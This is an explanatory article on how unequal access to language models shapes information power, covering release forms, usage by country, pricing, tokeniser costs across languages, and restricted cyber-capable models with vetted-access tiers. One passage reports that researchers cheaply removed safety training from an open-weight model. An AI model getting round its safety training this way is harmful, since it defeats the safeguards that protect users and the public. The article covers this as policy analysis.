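# Uneven access to powerful language models and its effect on who holds information power

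## What is access to a language model, and how does it give power over information?

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and produces new text in response to requests. The same model can translate a contract, summarise a court file, write software or draft a grant application. Some models are much more capable than others, and not everyone can use the same ones. Access to a model means the practical ability to use it, which depends on permission, price, equipment, language and skill. Information power means the ability to affect what others know, decide or receive by finding, processing, producing or withholding information better than they can. Unequal access can lead to unequal information power in several ways, some of which apply even when everyone gains something.

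### Models, weights and tokens

A language model is made of simple processing units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strength of each connection between them, a number called a weight. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts. This is one reason few organisations produce frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The survey also distinguishes a model from the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, content filters and web access to a model such as GPT-5. An agent is a system with tools and memory that let it plan and carry out a task with little supervision.

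Most users have hosted access, which means that the model and its weights stay on the provider's computers and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Providers commonly charge API customers by the token, the unit of text that a model processes. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly three-quarters of a word, so a 90,000-word report comes to about 120,000 tokens. The ratio can differ in other languages. Many recent models also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI bills those tokens as output although the customer never sees them. Longer reasoning helps with hard problems, so a customer who can pay for more of it may get better answers from the same model.

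### From internal use to downloadable weights

Public argument tends to treat release as a choice between open and closed. Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, proposed a scale instead. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights, and fully open, where training data and code come with the weights. For the question of who holds power, the positions that count most are these:

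| Form of release | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | Some or all of the developer's staff | The developer | Anything |
| Restricted access | Users whom the developer or a government has approved | The developer | Monitor, limit, update, withdraw |
| Public hosted access | Anyone who accepts the terms and pays any fee | The developer | Monitor, limit, update, withdraw |
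| Open-weight model | Anyone with suitable equipment, or with a host that has it | Anyone who downloads them | Very little about copies already downloaded |

A developer can require users to get approval before they use a hosted model or download one, although Solaiman considered this unreliable for downloads, because an approved user can pass the file on. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months in 2019, to leave time for research on harms. Stability AI also tried a staged release in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, opening a hosted version first, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

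Access limits are easier to enforce on a hosted model. Some developers run trusted-access programmes, in which they vet users before giving them a restricted model or looser safeguards. This gives them the power to decide who gets access. In 2023, well before the restrictions of 2026, Solaiman listed this concentration of power among the drawbacks of restricting access.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names five properties that distinguish models with downloadable weights: more people can access them, they allow more customisation, users can adapt and run them locally, the developer cannot withdraw access, and the developer cannot monitor use. These properties support arguments both for and against open weights, because no one can take the model away from a user, even to stop harmful use.

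Solaiman's scale describes what a developer does with a model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, object that it does not separate how capable a system may become from who may obtain a given capability. They propose that public bodies decide who gets access, with weak models open to all, stronger ones available to registered users, and frontier models reserved for vetted organisations. The proposal is untested, but it shows that the decision about access need not belong to the developer.

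### Available and accessible

People who are allowed to use a model may still get little use from it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish availability, which release determines, from accessibility. Accessibility depends on resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces and the ease of adapting a model) and utility (what the model is good for, including the languages it handles).

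Their figures from early 2025 illustrate this, though the prices are out of date. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, but running it took at least eight specialised NVIDIA chips in a compressed version and eleven at full precision. The chips cost $200,000 to $300,000, not including servers. GPT-4 was closed, and OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for it, so feeding in the 120,000-token report from the example above would have cost $1.20. A small charity could therefore afford to use GPT-4 but not to buy the chips for Llama, even though Llama was free to download. It could, however, rent Llama from a company that had the chips, at about half GPT-4's price for input. Small models that ran on a personal computer were also available, but they performed less well.

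Ease of use affects who can use language models as much as money does. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had run one themselves in Python, a programming language. Far fewer had run one, even though the audience had come to hear about AI policy. A simple interface makes models easier for everyone to use, including people with violent plans. Solaiman gives the example of the man who prepared the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion outside a Trump hotel with help from ChatGPT.

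### One agent against fifty

Access to a language model can range from using a chat window to running a workforce of agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2026) divides the differences between users into three dimensions. Availability is whether someone can use even one agent, given the law, the market, the cost and their own skills. Quality covers the agent's reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to tools and databases, and disposition, such as how hard it bargains. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once.

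A hypothetical example shows how these combine. A city invites bids to maintain its street lamps and gives firms ten days to respond. Two thousand public documents are relevant to the bid, including old contracts, council minutes and fault records. Firm A has one basic agent, Firm B has fifty strong ones, and each agent needs ten minutes per document. Running continuously, Firm A's agent processes 1,440 documents, or 72%, by the deadline. Firm B's agents finish all 2,000 in six hours and forty minutes, which leaves the firm more than nine days to price the work, compare its draft with earlier winning bids and rewrite it.

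Now suppose one document contains a clause making the contractor pay for storm damage. A basic agent reading that document flags the clause six times in ten, and a strong agent nine times in ten. If the clause is equally likely to be in any of the documents, A has a 0.72 × 0.6, or about 43%, chance of catching it, while B has a 90% chance. A may well bid too low and win a contract it regrets, or raise its price to cover unknown risks and lose the bid. A third firm, in a country where no provider sells such agents, has no agent to check the documents.

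A could make up for a weak agent by running several, provided their errors are independent. Three basic agents would then have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of catching the clause, which is better than one strong agent's chance. But three copies of one model tend to miss the same things, and if their errors coincide completely, the chance stays at 60%. Sharp and colleagues cite research indicating that several limited agents can outperform a single better one, particularly when they use different models, instructions or tools, but that returns can fall off sharply when the agents are much alike. The same limit applies to B, whose fifty copies are excellent for dividing up two thousand documents but much less useful as separate opinions on the right price.

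They argue that agents differ from older digital tools in two ways. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and agents can compete with each other directly by bidding and negotiating for their users. Cheap, capable agents could also narrow the gap in power by letting a small firm do what once took a large staff. But people with few alternatives may come to depend on agents most, and so suffer most when a service fails or changes. They acknowledge that most of this has not been measured.

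### Four routes from access to power

Firm B's advantage is an old kind of power. The social psychologist Bertram Raven counted information among the bases of social power, alongside reward, coercion, legitimate authority, expertise and personal appeal. In Raven's scheme, people yield to informational power because the content itself persuades them. For example, a patient who takes a pill because a doctor said so yields to expertise, while one who takes it after seeing a blood test yields to information, and would have done so whoever had produced the result.

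Raven's idea fits information that someone shares, but withholding information can be worth more. Donohue, Tichenor and Olien (1973) argued in *Mass Media Functions, Knowledge and Social Control* that power rests on control of knowledge rather than on knowledge itself, and that selective withholding is one way to exercise it. Writing about scientific elites, they called a monopoly of knowledge "as attractive a social goal as monopoly of a commercial market".

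Economists study the same imbalance as information asymmetry, a situation in which one party to a deal knows much more than the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with asymmetric information* (2001), which announced that year's economics prize, gives the example of borrowers, who know more than lenders about whether they will repay. George Akerlof, one of the three winners, showed that when buyers cannot judge quality, a market can shrink to its worst goods, which hurts even honest sellers who know their goods are good. Joseph Stiglitz, another winner, showed how the less informed party can get information from the other. For example, an insurer can offer lower premiums with higher deductibles, and customers reveal their risk by the policy they choose. A language model can therefore widen an asymmetry or remove one, depending on which side has access to it.

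There are four routes by which a stronger model can add to its user's information power.

Access to a language model can give a group power by helping it find hidden facts before others do. For example, the first to find a flaw in a widely used program can repair it, exploit it, sell it or say nothing. This advantage lasts only until others find the flaw too, so it depends heavily on lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its arrival in a model that a given group can use. Fear of this use of models motivated much of the restriction that began in April 2026.

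**Processing public facts faster.** The street-lamp documents were all public, and B's advantage was getting through them before the deadline. Disclosure laws and open archives give less protection than they seem to when only some people can read and understand the material in time.

**Producing new knowledge.** A language model can help create new information, such as a drug compound or chip design. The owner can patent it, publish it or keep it secret. A patent continues to exclude others long after they get an equally good model, so a short lead in access can give a lasting advantage.

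**Persuading or bargaining.** Weaker models seem to bargain worse. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in simulated supply-chain deals, the weakest tier of models was about ten times as likely as the stronger tiers to accept an agreement that left its own side worse off than no deal. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites other early evidence of predictable losses for the ill-equipped side. It does not settle whether this is worse than existing inequality, and it predicts that agents will weaken online platforms' hold on their users.

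Giving an agent better information than the other side, rather than a better model, has had mixed results in bargaining experiments. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had five models bargain over cheap commodities, with 80 trials for each arrangement of who knew what. With all five, the gains shifted away from the informed party, the opposite of what game theory predicts. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), giving the seller knowledge of the buyer's preferences helped the buyer and slightly hurt the seller. The agents accurately estimated what the other side wanted but failed to use those estimates for their own benefit. However, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a supplier agent that did exploit privileged knowledge of a purchaser's position once the asymmetry was large. Better information seems to give an agent a bargaining advantage only when the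 agent is disposed to exploit it. Developers and users can change that disposition, so the accommodating behaviour in these experiments offers the weaker party little protection.

### Knowing more and still losing ground

All four routes would work if access were unequal, but equal access would not necessarily end the inequality, as research on newspapers suggested. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that as mass media bring more information into a society, people of higher socioeconomic status acquire it faster than those of lower status, and the gap between them grows. They called this the knowledge-gap hypothesis. They expected the gap to grow because educated people read better, already know more about the topics, talk to more people about them and choose to follow them, and because newspapers wrote for such readers.

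Tichenor and colleagues' best evidence came from American opinion polls on whether humans would reach the moon. In 1949 fewer than 20% of college-educated respondents believed it. By 1965 more than 80% did, compared with 38% of people with only a grade-school education. The gap between the groups had grown from less than 20 percentage points to more than 40, although both had moved towards the truth. A newspaper strike in 1959 allowed a rough test of whether the gap narrows when people get less news. College-educated people outscored the high-school-educated on an 11-question current events quiz by 1.08 points in a town that still had its paper, and by only 0.44 in a town that had gone without one for a week. They treated this result as tentative, since the towns differed in other ways and nobody had tested the residents before the strike.

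The hypothesis concerns relative position, and its proposers explicitly denied that the poorly informed must end up knowing less than before. If two groups start with 10 and 20 units of knowledge and rise to 15 and 40, the weaker group knows 50% more than it did, but its level has fallen from 50% to 37.5% of the other group's. Whether the gap has widened can also depend on how it is measured. If the groups had instead risen to 18 and 32, the difference between them would have grown from 10 to 14 units, while the weaker group's level would have risen to about 56% of the other's. Reports that a gap has widened or narrowed therefore need to state which measure they used.

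Whether absolute or relative gains matter depends on the situation. A patient who understands a diagnosis better is better off regardless of how much other people understand. Firm A may use its one basic agent to write its best bid ever and still lose the contract to a better bid from Firm B.

Some people can also end up knowing less than before. In a study of American media, Prior (2005) found that average political knowledge stayed about level despite a huge growth in available news, because it rose among people who liked news and fell among those who used the wider choice to watch something else.

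A knowledge gap closes when the faster group has nothing left to learn and the slower group catches up. Tichenor and colleagues thought the 1969 moon landing had probably closed the gap in belief that humans could reach the moon, but they expected the press to drop most topics before the slower group caught up. Similarly, a more powerful language model adds little on tasks that a cheap one already does well enough, such as translating a routine letter. But when success means beating someone else, access to the best model remains an advantage as long as frontier models keep improving.

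Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, suggests that as access to generative AI spreads, the dividing line will be the ability to judge what a model produces, with less educated users more inclined to accept its output uncritically. Morisco offers no data, but an experiment with students, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), supports part of the idea. Strong and weak students both learned more with AI, and the benefit did not vary detectably with their grades (p = 0.59). The paper describes this as a compression of inequality, which overstates the result. A levelling effect would mean that the gap between stronger and weaker performers shrank when both got the same tool, and the study detected no change in the gap. The students who pulled ahead differed from those who fell behind in how fluently they could work with the AI.

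## Who has less access because of price, country, language or skill?

Most people with poor access to language models lack a reliable internet connection, money or practice, or don't speak a language that the models handle well. Some live where the main providers offer no service. Usage figures are the best evidence of this inequality, but they measure access only roughly, because some people who could use a model choose not to.

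### Use by country and income

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates of generative AI use, measured as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. That share reached 18.8% worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to a September 2026 article by the Thai news site RYT9. It was 28.8% in the Global North (the wealthy industrialised countries) and 16.2% in the Global South (which includes most of Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia).

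| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | South's rate as a share of the North's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

Microsoft warns in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) of a widening divide, with adoption growing more than twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South. That is true in percentage points, but relative to its starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South that quarter, and slightly faster in the South the next quarter. The gap in points has widened steadily and the ratio has hardly changed, so the South is not catching up on either measure.

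Richer countries generally use AI more. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Microsoft's method, found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies, but there are large exceptions. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3%, while the United States, home to several leading developers, ranked only 21st in the first quarter of 2026, with 31.3%. IT-Online, a South African news site, reported that South Africa ranked 46th with 23.1%, two places above Japan. Americans do not lack access, so some of the variation must come from demand.

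The estimates also have technical limits. Microsoft starts from anonymised activity on its own platforms and scales it up to account for each country's devices, internet access and population. Coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes. Someone who asks a free chatbot one question counts the same as someone who runs a team of agents all day.

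Measures of AI use show a much steeper divide. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user in May 2025 as low-income countries, eight times as many as lower-middle-income countries and three times as many as upper-middle-income ones. Because these figures cover only people who are already online, lack of internet access cannot explain the gaps. The figures cover only ChatGPT and are well over a year old.

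In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the working-age population. The ratio was 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Per working-age person, Singapore's use was therefore 23 times Nigeria's. Anthropic also found that 1% higher GDP per person was associated with 0.7% higher use. If that relationship holds across the whole range, a country ten times as rich has about five times the use (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

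More recent data show use becoming more concentrated among countries but less concentrated among US states. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the 20 countries with the heaviest use accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% three months earlier. Inside the United States, the top five states' share fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026, although the states were converging more slowly than before. These figures cover one company, whose customers do an unusual amount of programming. In poorer countries, a small group of technical early adopters still accounts for most use, and their requests are sometimes more complex than those from richer places. A software developer in Lagos may therefore use language models much more like a developer in Singapore than like most people in Nigeria.

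### How much of the gap is about connections?

According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the Global North had internet access in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 65.7% in the Global South. Electricity reached 98.1% of people in the North and 88.9% in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives an AI usage rate of about 31% among connected people in the North and 23% in the South.

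As a rough estimate, if the South had the North's level of internet access, and the newly connected people took up AI at the same rate as people in the South who are already online, use in the South would rise from 15.4% to about 21%. That would close almost half of the 12-point gap. Equal uptake is a generous assumption, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated. At least half of the gap therefore has some other cause, such as price, language, skill or less reason to use the product.

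### What a subscription buys

Free users get limited use of strong models. In 2025 OpenAI sold two main personal subscriptions to ChatGPT. Plus cost $20 a month and raised the limits. Pro cost $200 a month, nearly removed the limits, and added a mode that spent longer reasoning about hard problems. Anthropic charged $20 a month for Claude Pro, $100 for a plan with five times as much use, and $200 for one with twenty times as much. Claude subscribers who could afford the $200 plan therefore paid half as much per unit of use as those on the $20 plan.

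Usage limits matter most for demanding work. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. An allowance that covers fifteen explanations might run out after a single app. Conversations on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. The limit on a free account will hardly affect someone who wants a recipe, but it will soon interrupt someone trying to start a software business.

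The same subscription price is a heavier burden on people with lower incomes. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, or 0.29% of the median US household income, which the Census Bureau put at $83,730 in 2024. The World Bank classes Malawi as a low-income country, which in 2024 meant an average national income of no more than $1,135 per person. A household of five at that ceiling would have $5,675 a year, and the subscription would take 4.2% of it, nearly 15 times the American share. A $200 monthly plan would take 2.9% of the American household's income and 42% of the low-income household's. The burden in Malawi is even heavier, because the country's average income is well below the ceiling and a median household usually has less than the average.

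### Why the same sentence can cost more in another language

When providers charge by the token, using a model costs more in some languages because they need more tokens to express the same thing. The number of tokens depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A common method starts with single bytes, the basic units of computer storage, and repeatedly joins the pairs that occur most often in a large sample of text. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in rarer languages remain split into several. Some scripts also use more bytes per character. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, a basic English letter takes one byte, while a character in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three.

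*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that translations of the same text can differ in token count by up to 15 times. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, having a model read a document costs three times as much, and only a third as much text fits into the model at once. A firm working in that language may therefore have to split a contract that a competitor working in English could feed in whole.

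Better tokenisers have closed much of this gap for some large languages. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it gave the example of a short greeting that had needed 27 tokens in English and 145 in Gujarati, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers. The new tokeniser reduced these counts to 24 and 33, so the greeting went from costing more than five times as much in Gujarati as in English to about 1.4 times as much. The improvement depended on the developer choosing to give such languages more weight, and developers have less commercial reason to do this for smaller languages.

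The gap in answer quality between languages has also narrowed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-4o scored only 9 points lower. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points. Microsoft believes that better Japanese helped drive adoption in Japan, and it points to a similar surge in South Korea after GPT-5 improved on Korean. Japan also introduced new national AI policies over the same period, so the language improvements may not explain all of the growth there.

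Japanese is a favourable case because it has a rich market and an enormous amount of digital text. Languages with little digital text to train on remain a problem. In Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, countries where such languages dominate, including Malawi and Laos, had lower AI use even after adjustment for GDP and internet access. Multiple-choice scores may also overstate a model's ability, since picking the right answer in Yoruba is easier than writing a clear Yoruba letter to a Nigerian court. People in these countries can often switch to English or French, which helps those with the most schooling but leaves out many others.

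### Countries without official service

Some people cannot buy a subscription because of where they live. In 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. US sanctions restrict much trade with Iran and North Korea. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use its models to serve a rival military or train competing models. It also extended the ban to firms anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions. These exclusions predate the government orders of 2026, which cut off foreign users who previously had access.

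The exclusions affect Iranians more than Chinese users, who have strong domestic models, while Iranians have far fewer alternatives of their own. According to Microsoft, the share of Iranians using generative AI still rose by 31% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, one of the fastest increases anywhere. Even allowing for the poor data coverage of Iran, people there are evidently finding something to use, whether foreign services reached through a disguised connection, Chinese products or models that anyone can download. It is hard to build a business on unofficial access, because a provider can close the account whenever it discovers where the user is.

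### Equal access, unequal benefit

Practice seems to help people get more from the same model. Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, and found that the experienced group's conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was 3 points when both groups did the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points after further adjustment for the model, the type of use and the country. If experience causes the difference, people who get access late start behind even when they get the same model. But Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and people who found it useless had probably left before they could become experienced users. The 3 to 5 point advantage is also small compared with the differences in use between countries.

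Randomised trials of AI tutors give better evidence on what access alone can do. In Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, eight weeks of teacher-led work with a tutor based on Google DeepMind's Gemini model raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to the company's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). That gain is more than a typical year's progress and would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The stronger students gained most, however, so the tool also widened the gap between students, much as Tichenor and colleagues expected newspapers to do.

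*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) studied the online learning platform Khan Academy with an AI tutor added, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students had the tutor, an internet connection and their school's support, but they seldom asked the tutor for help. As a result, the gains were small and similar to those from the platform without the tutor.

In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, while in Tennessee much depended on whether a student chose to ask. That may explain the difference in results, but the trials also differed in country, product and starting level, so comparing them cannot show whether it does. Stronger students do not always gain more, since the benefit did not vary detectably with grades in the student experiment described in the previous section. If a school system buys the same tutor for everyone, the effect on inequality will probably depend on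 how teachers use it.

### Fast uptake and free subscriptions

The case for optimism is that chatbots are spreading to poorer countries faster than earlier technologies did. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. But middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Where people already have smartphones, a chatbot needs no new power stations or telephone lines, so it can spread as quickly as any other app. Twelve of the fifteen economies where Microsoft found the fastest growth in use since mid-2025 are in Asia, including Laos, Cambodia and Mongolia as well as South Korea and Japan.

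Middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, so half of the traffic was still less than their share of the population. In April 2025 low-income countries produced less than 1% of ChatGPT's traffic, while middle-income countries produced over 40%, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025). AI has spread fast in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, and the size of these countries can obscure how little has changed in the low-income group.

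Governments and companies have also tried making access free. In 2025 Estonia agreed with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, to secondary school students and teachers, starting with the 10th and 11th grades. Greece agreed to a pilot in its secondary schools the same year. In India, OpenAI introduced a cheaper commercial plan, ChatGPT Go, at 399 rupees a month, about a fifth of what Plus cost there, and in November 2025 began offering new subscribers a free year.

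Such offers can bring a good model to millions of people who would not have paid for one. They do nothing for people without an internet connection, and the Tennessee trial gives reason to doubt that people will use a free account much without being taught how. Estonia and Greece are also high-income countries with good internet access, so their deals reach people who were already relatively well placed. After a free year, the provider can raise the price once people rely on the service. The World Bank advises developing countries not to become more dependent on any single supplier. Its paper *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI", meaning affordable tools built for particular tasks and adapted to local languages, which is often a more realistic aim than building a frontier model. A tool that helps a nurse in Malawi read a treatment guideline in Chichewa, the country's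 most widely spoken language, could do more good there than a subscription to the strongest model in English. It would not help a Malawian firm bidding against a foreign firm that has the strongest model.

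## Why do developers restrict their strongest models, and does it protect those left out?

The barriers of price, country, language and skill are mostly side effects of how companies build and sell models. Since April 2026, developers have deliberately withheld their strongest models from most customers, mainly because those models are very good at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. They argue that approved organisations can use the models to fix software that everyone relies on, so people without access benefit too. This works well for people whose software updates automatically, but much less well for organisations that maintain their own systems.

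### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released it in stages because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released the full version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers outside the company had already published a replica in August, so the delay had kept a model like it from the public for about six months.

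OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 only as a hosted model, at first to customers it picked from a waiting list. It gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, few others had the equipment to run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse more easily.

The policy researcher Toby Shevlane later named this approach structured access. As Toh and Jain summarise it, the developer offers a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, so it can enforce its rules, monitor use and cut people off. Safeguards on downloadable weights can be removed cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 70B with less than $200 of computing. Customers can attempt something similar on a hosted model if the provider lets them retrain it, but the provider can notice and close the account.

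### Project Glasswing

By spring 2026 Anthropic had a model that it thought was too risky to offer through ordinary hosted access. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to match the model soon, perhaps including some who would release theirs carelessly. It therefore gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that could repair important software.

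The named partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and a nonprofit, the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme. Others had to lobby Anthropic for access, and many spent two months doing so, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

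On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that a successful attack on these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the newcomers. They reportedly included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

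Choosing members by how many people an attack could affect gives large suppliers an advantage. This makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few approved users, but it almost inevitably excludes a small town's water company.

### One model, two products

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic began selling a model of this class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5, launched the same day, is the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to train a competing model on Claude's answers, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity restrictions. Within days, Anthropic suspended both products for everyone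 because of a White House directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic later restored them.

Both products cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so which one a customer could use depended on permission, not price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists the latest restricted version at a lower price, $8 and $40. A security scan that used ten million input tokens and one million output tokens would have cost $375 with Mythos Preview and $150 with Mythos 5, and would now cost $120.

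Most people lose very little from using the public version. On a test of scientific research tasks, the public model, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% and the restricted model, Mythos 5.2, scored 75.3%. People whose legitimate work resembles something dangerous lose more. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so a scientist developing a gene therapy got the older model's answers. Anthropic said it had deliberately set the classifiers to be cautious and planned a separate programme for a small number of biologists.

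### Who can apply

OpenAI has approved far more organisations. In April it named the first participants in Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security work, and set aside $10 million in credits (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*). The programme is now part of its Daybreak initiative. By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces (shared customer accounts), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, starting with the United States.

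On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program and began moving Glasswing members into the top tier. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help page on Daybreak.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, checking reported flaws | Identity check and basic account security; decision usually within two days |
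| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Simulated attacks that the system's owner has authorised | Proof of a track record, background checks, up to 75 users; target of two weeks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Review together with the US government, up to 25 users; no time target |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on a paid plan | Defensive work | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key |
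| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks and research on flaws | Separate approval and stronger checks |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lowest tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. All of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos, so a solo open-source maintainer can now use it with a passport, a phone to take a live photograph, and a paid account. On the cheapest eligible plan, Mythos use costs extra. OpenAI's Blue tier loosens the safeguards on only some models, and not on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model. Individuals cannot apply for the Red tier.

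A security-testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier if it has a recognised accreditation or has recently been credited with finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and supply evidence of recent work. These are reasonable tests of competence, but they favour established firms.

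The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) page also lists reasons for refusing an organisation. These include that its main business is outside defensive security, that Anthropic cannot verify its identity, and that it operates in a legal environment where someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By contrast, TechRadar reports that Daybreak's users include defence organisations and law enforcement agencies.

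OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidies, also without a guarantee. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it does not expect identity and use checks to prevent all misuse, and uses them alongside its other safeguards.

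### The argument for a head start

Differential access means giving defenders a capability before attackers can get it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* applies the term to Glasswing. The reasoning is that the same skill can repair a flaw or exploit it, so releasing a very capable model to everyone gives attackers that skill on the first day. But if the developer releases it to no one, attackers may still steal, build or download a model with similar capabilities later, and defenders will have had no chance to prepare. The developer should therefore start with defenders who can keep the model secure and whose work protects many others, and should keep this first group smaller when the capability is more dangerous.

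Supporters of differential access also recognise that some important organisations cannot make good use of such a model. A small hospital, for example, may have no one who can check the results or protect the account from thieves. Giving the hospital a login would achieve little, because it needs a supplier or security company to do the work for it.

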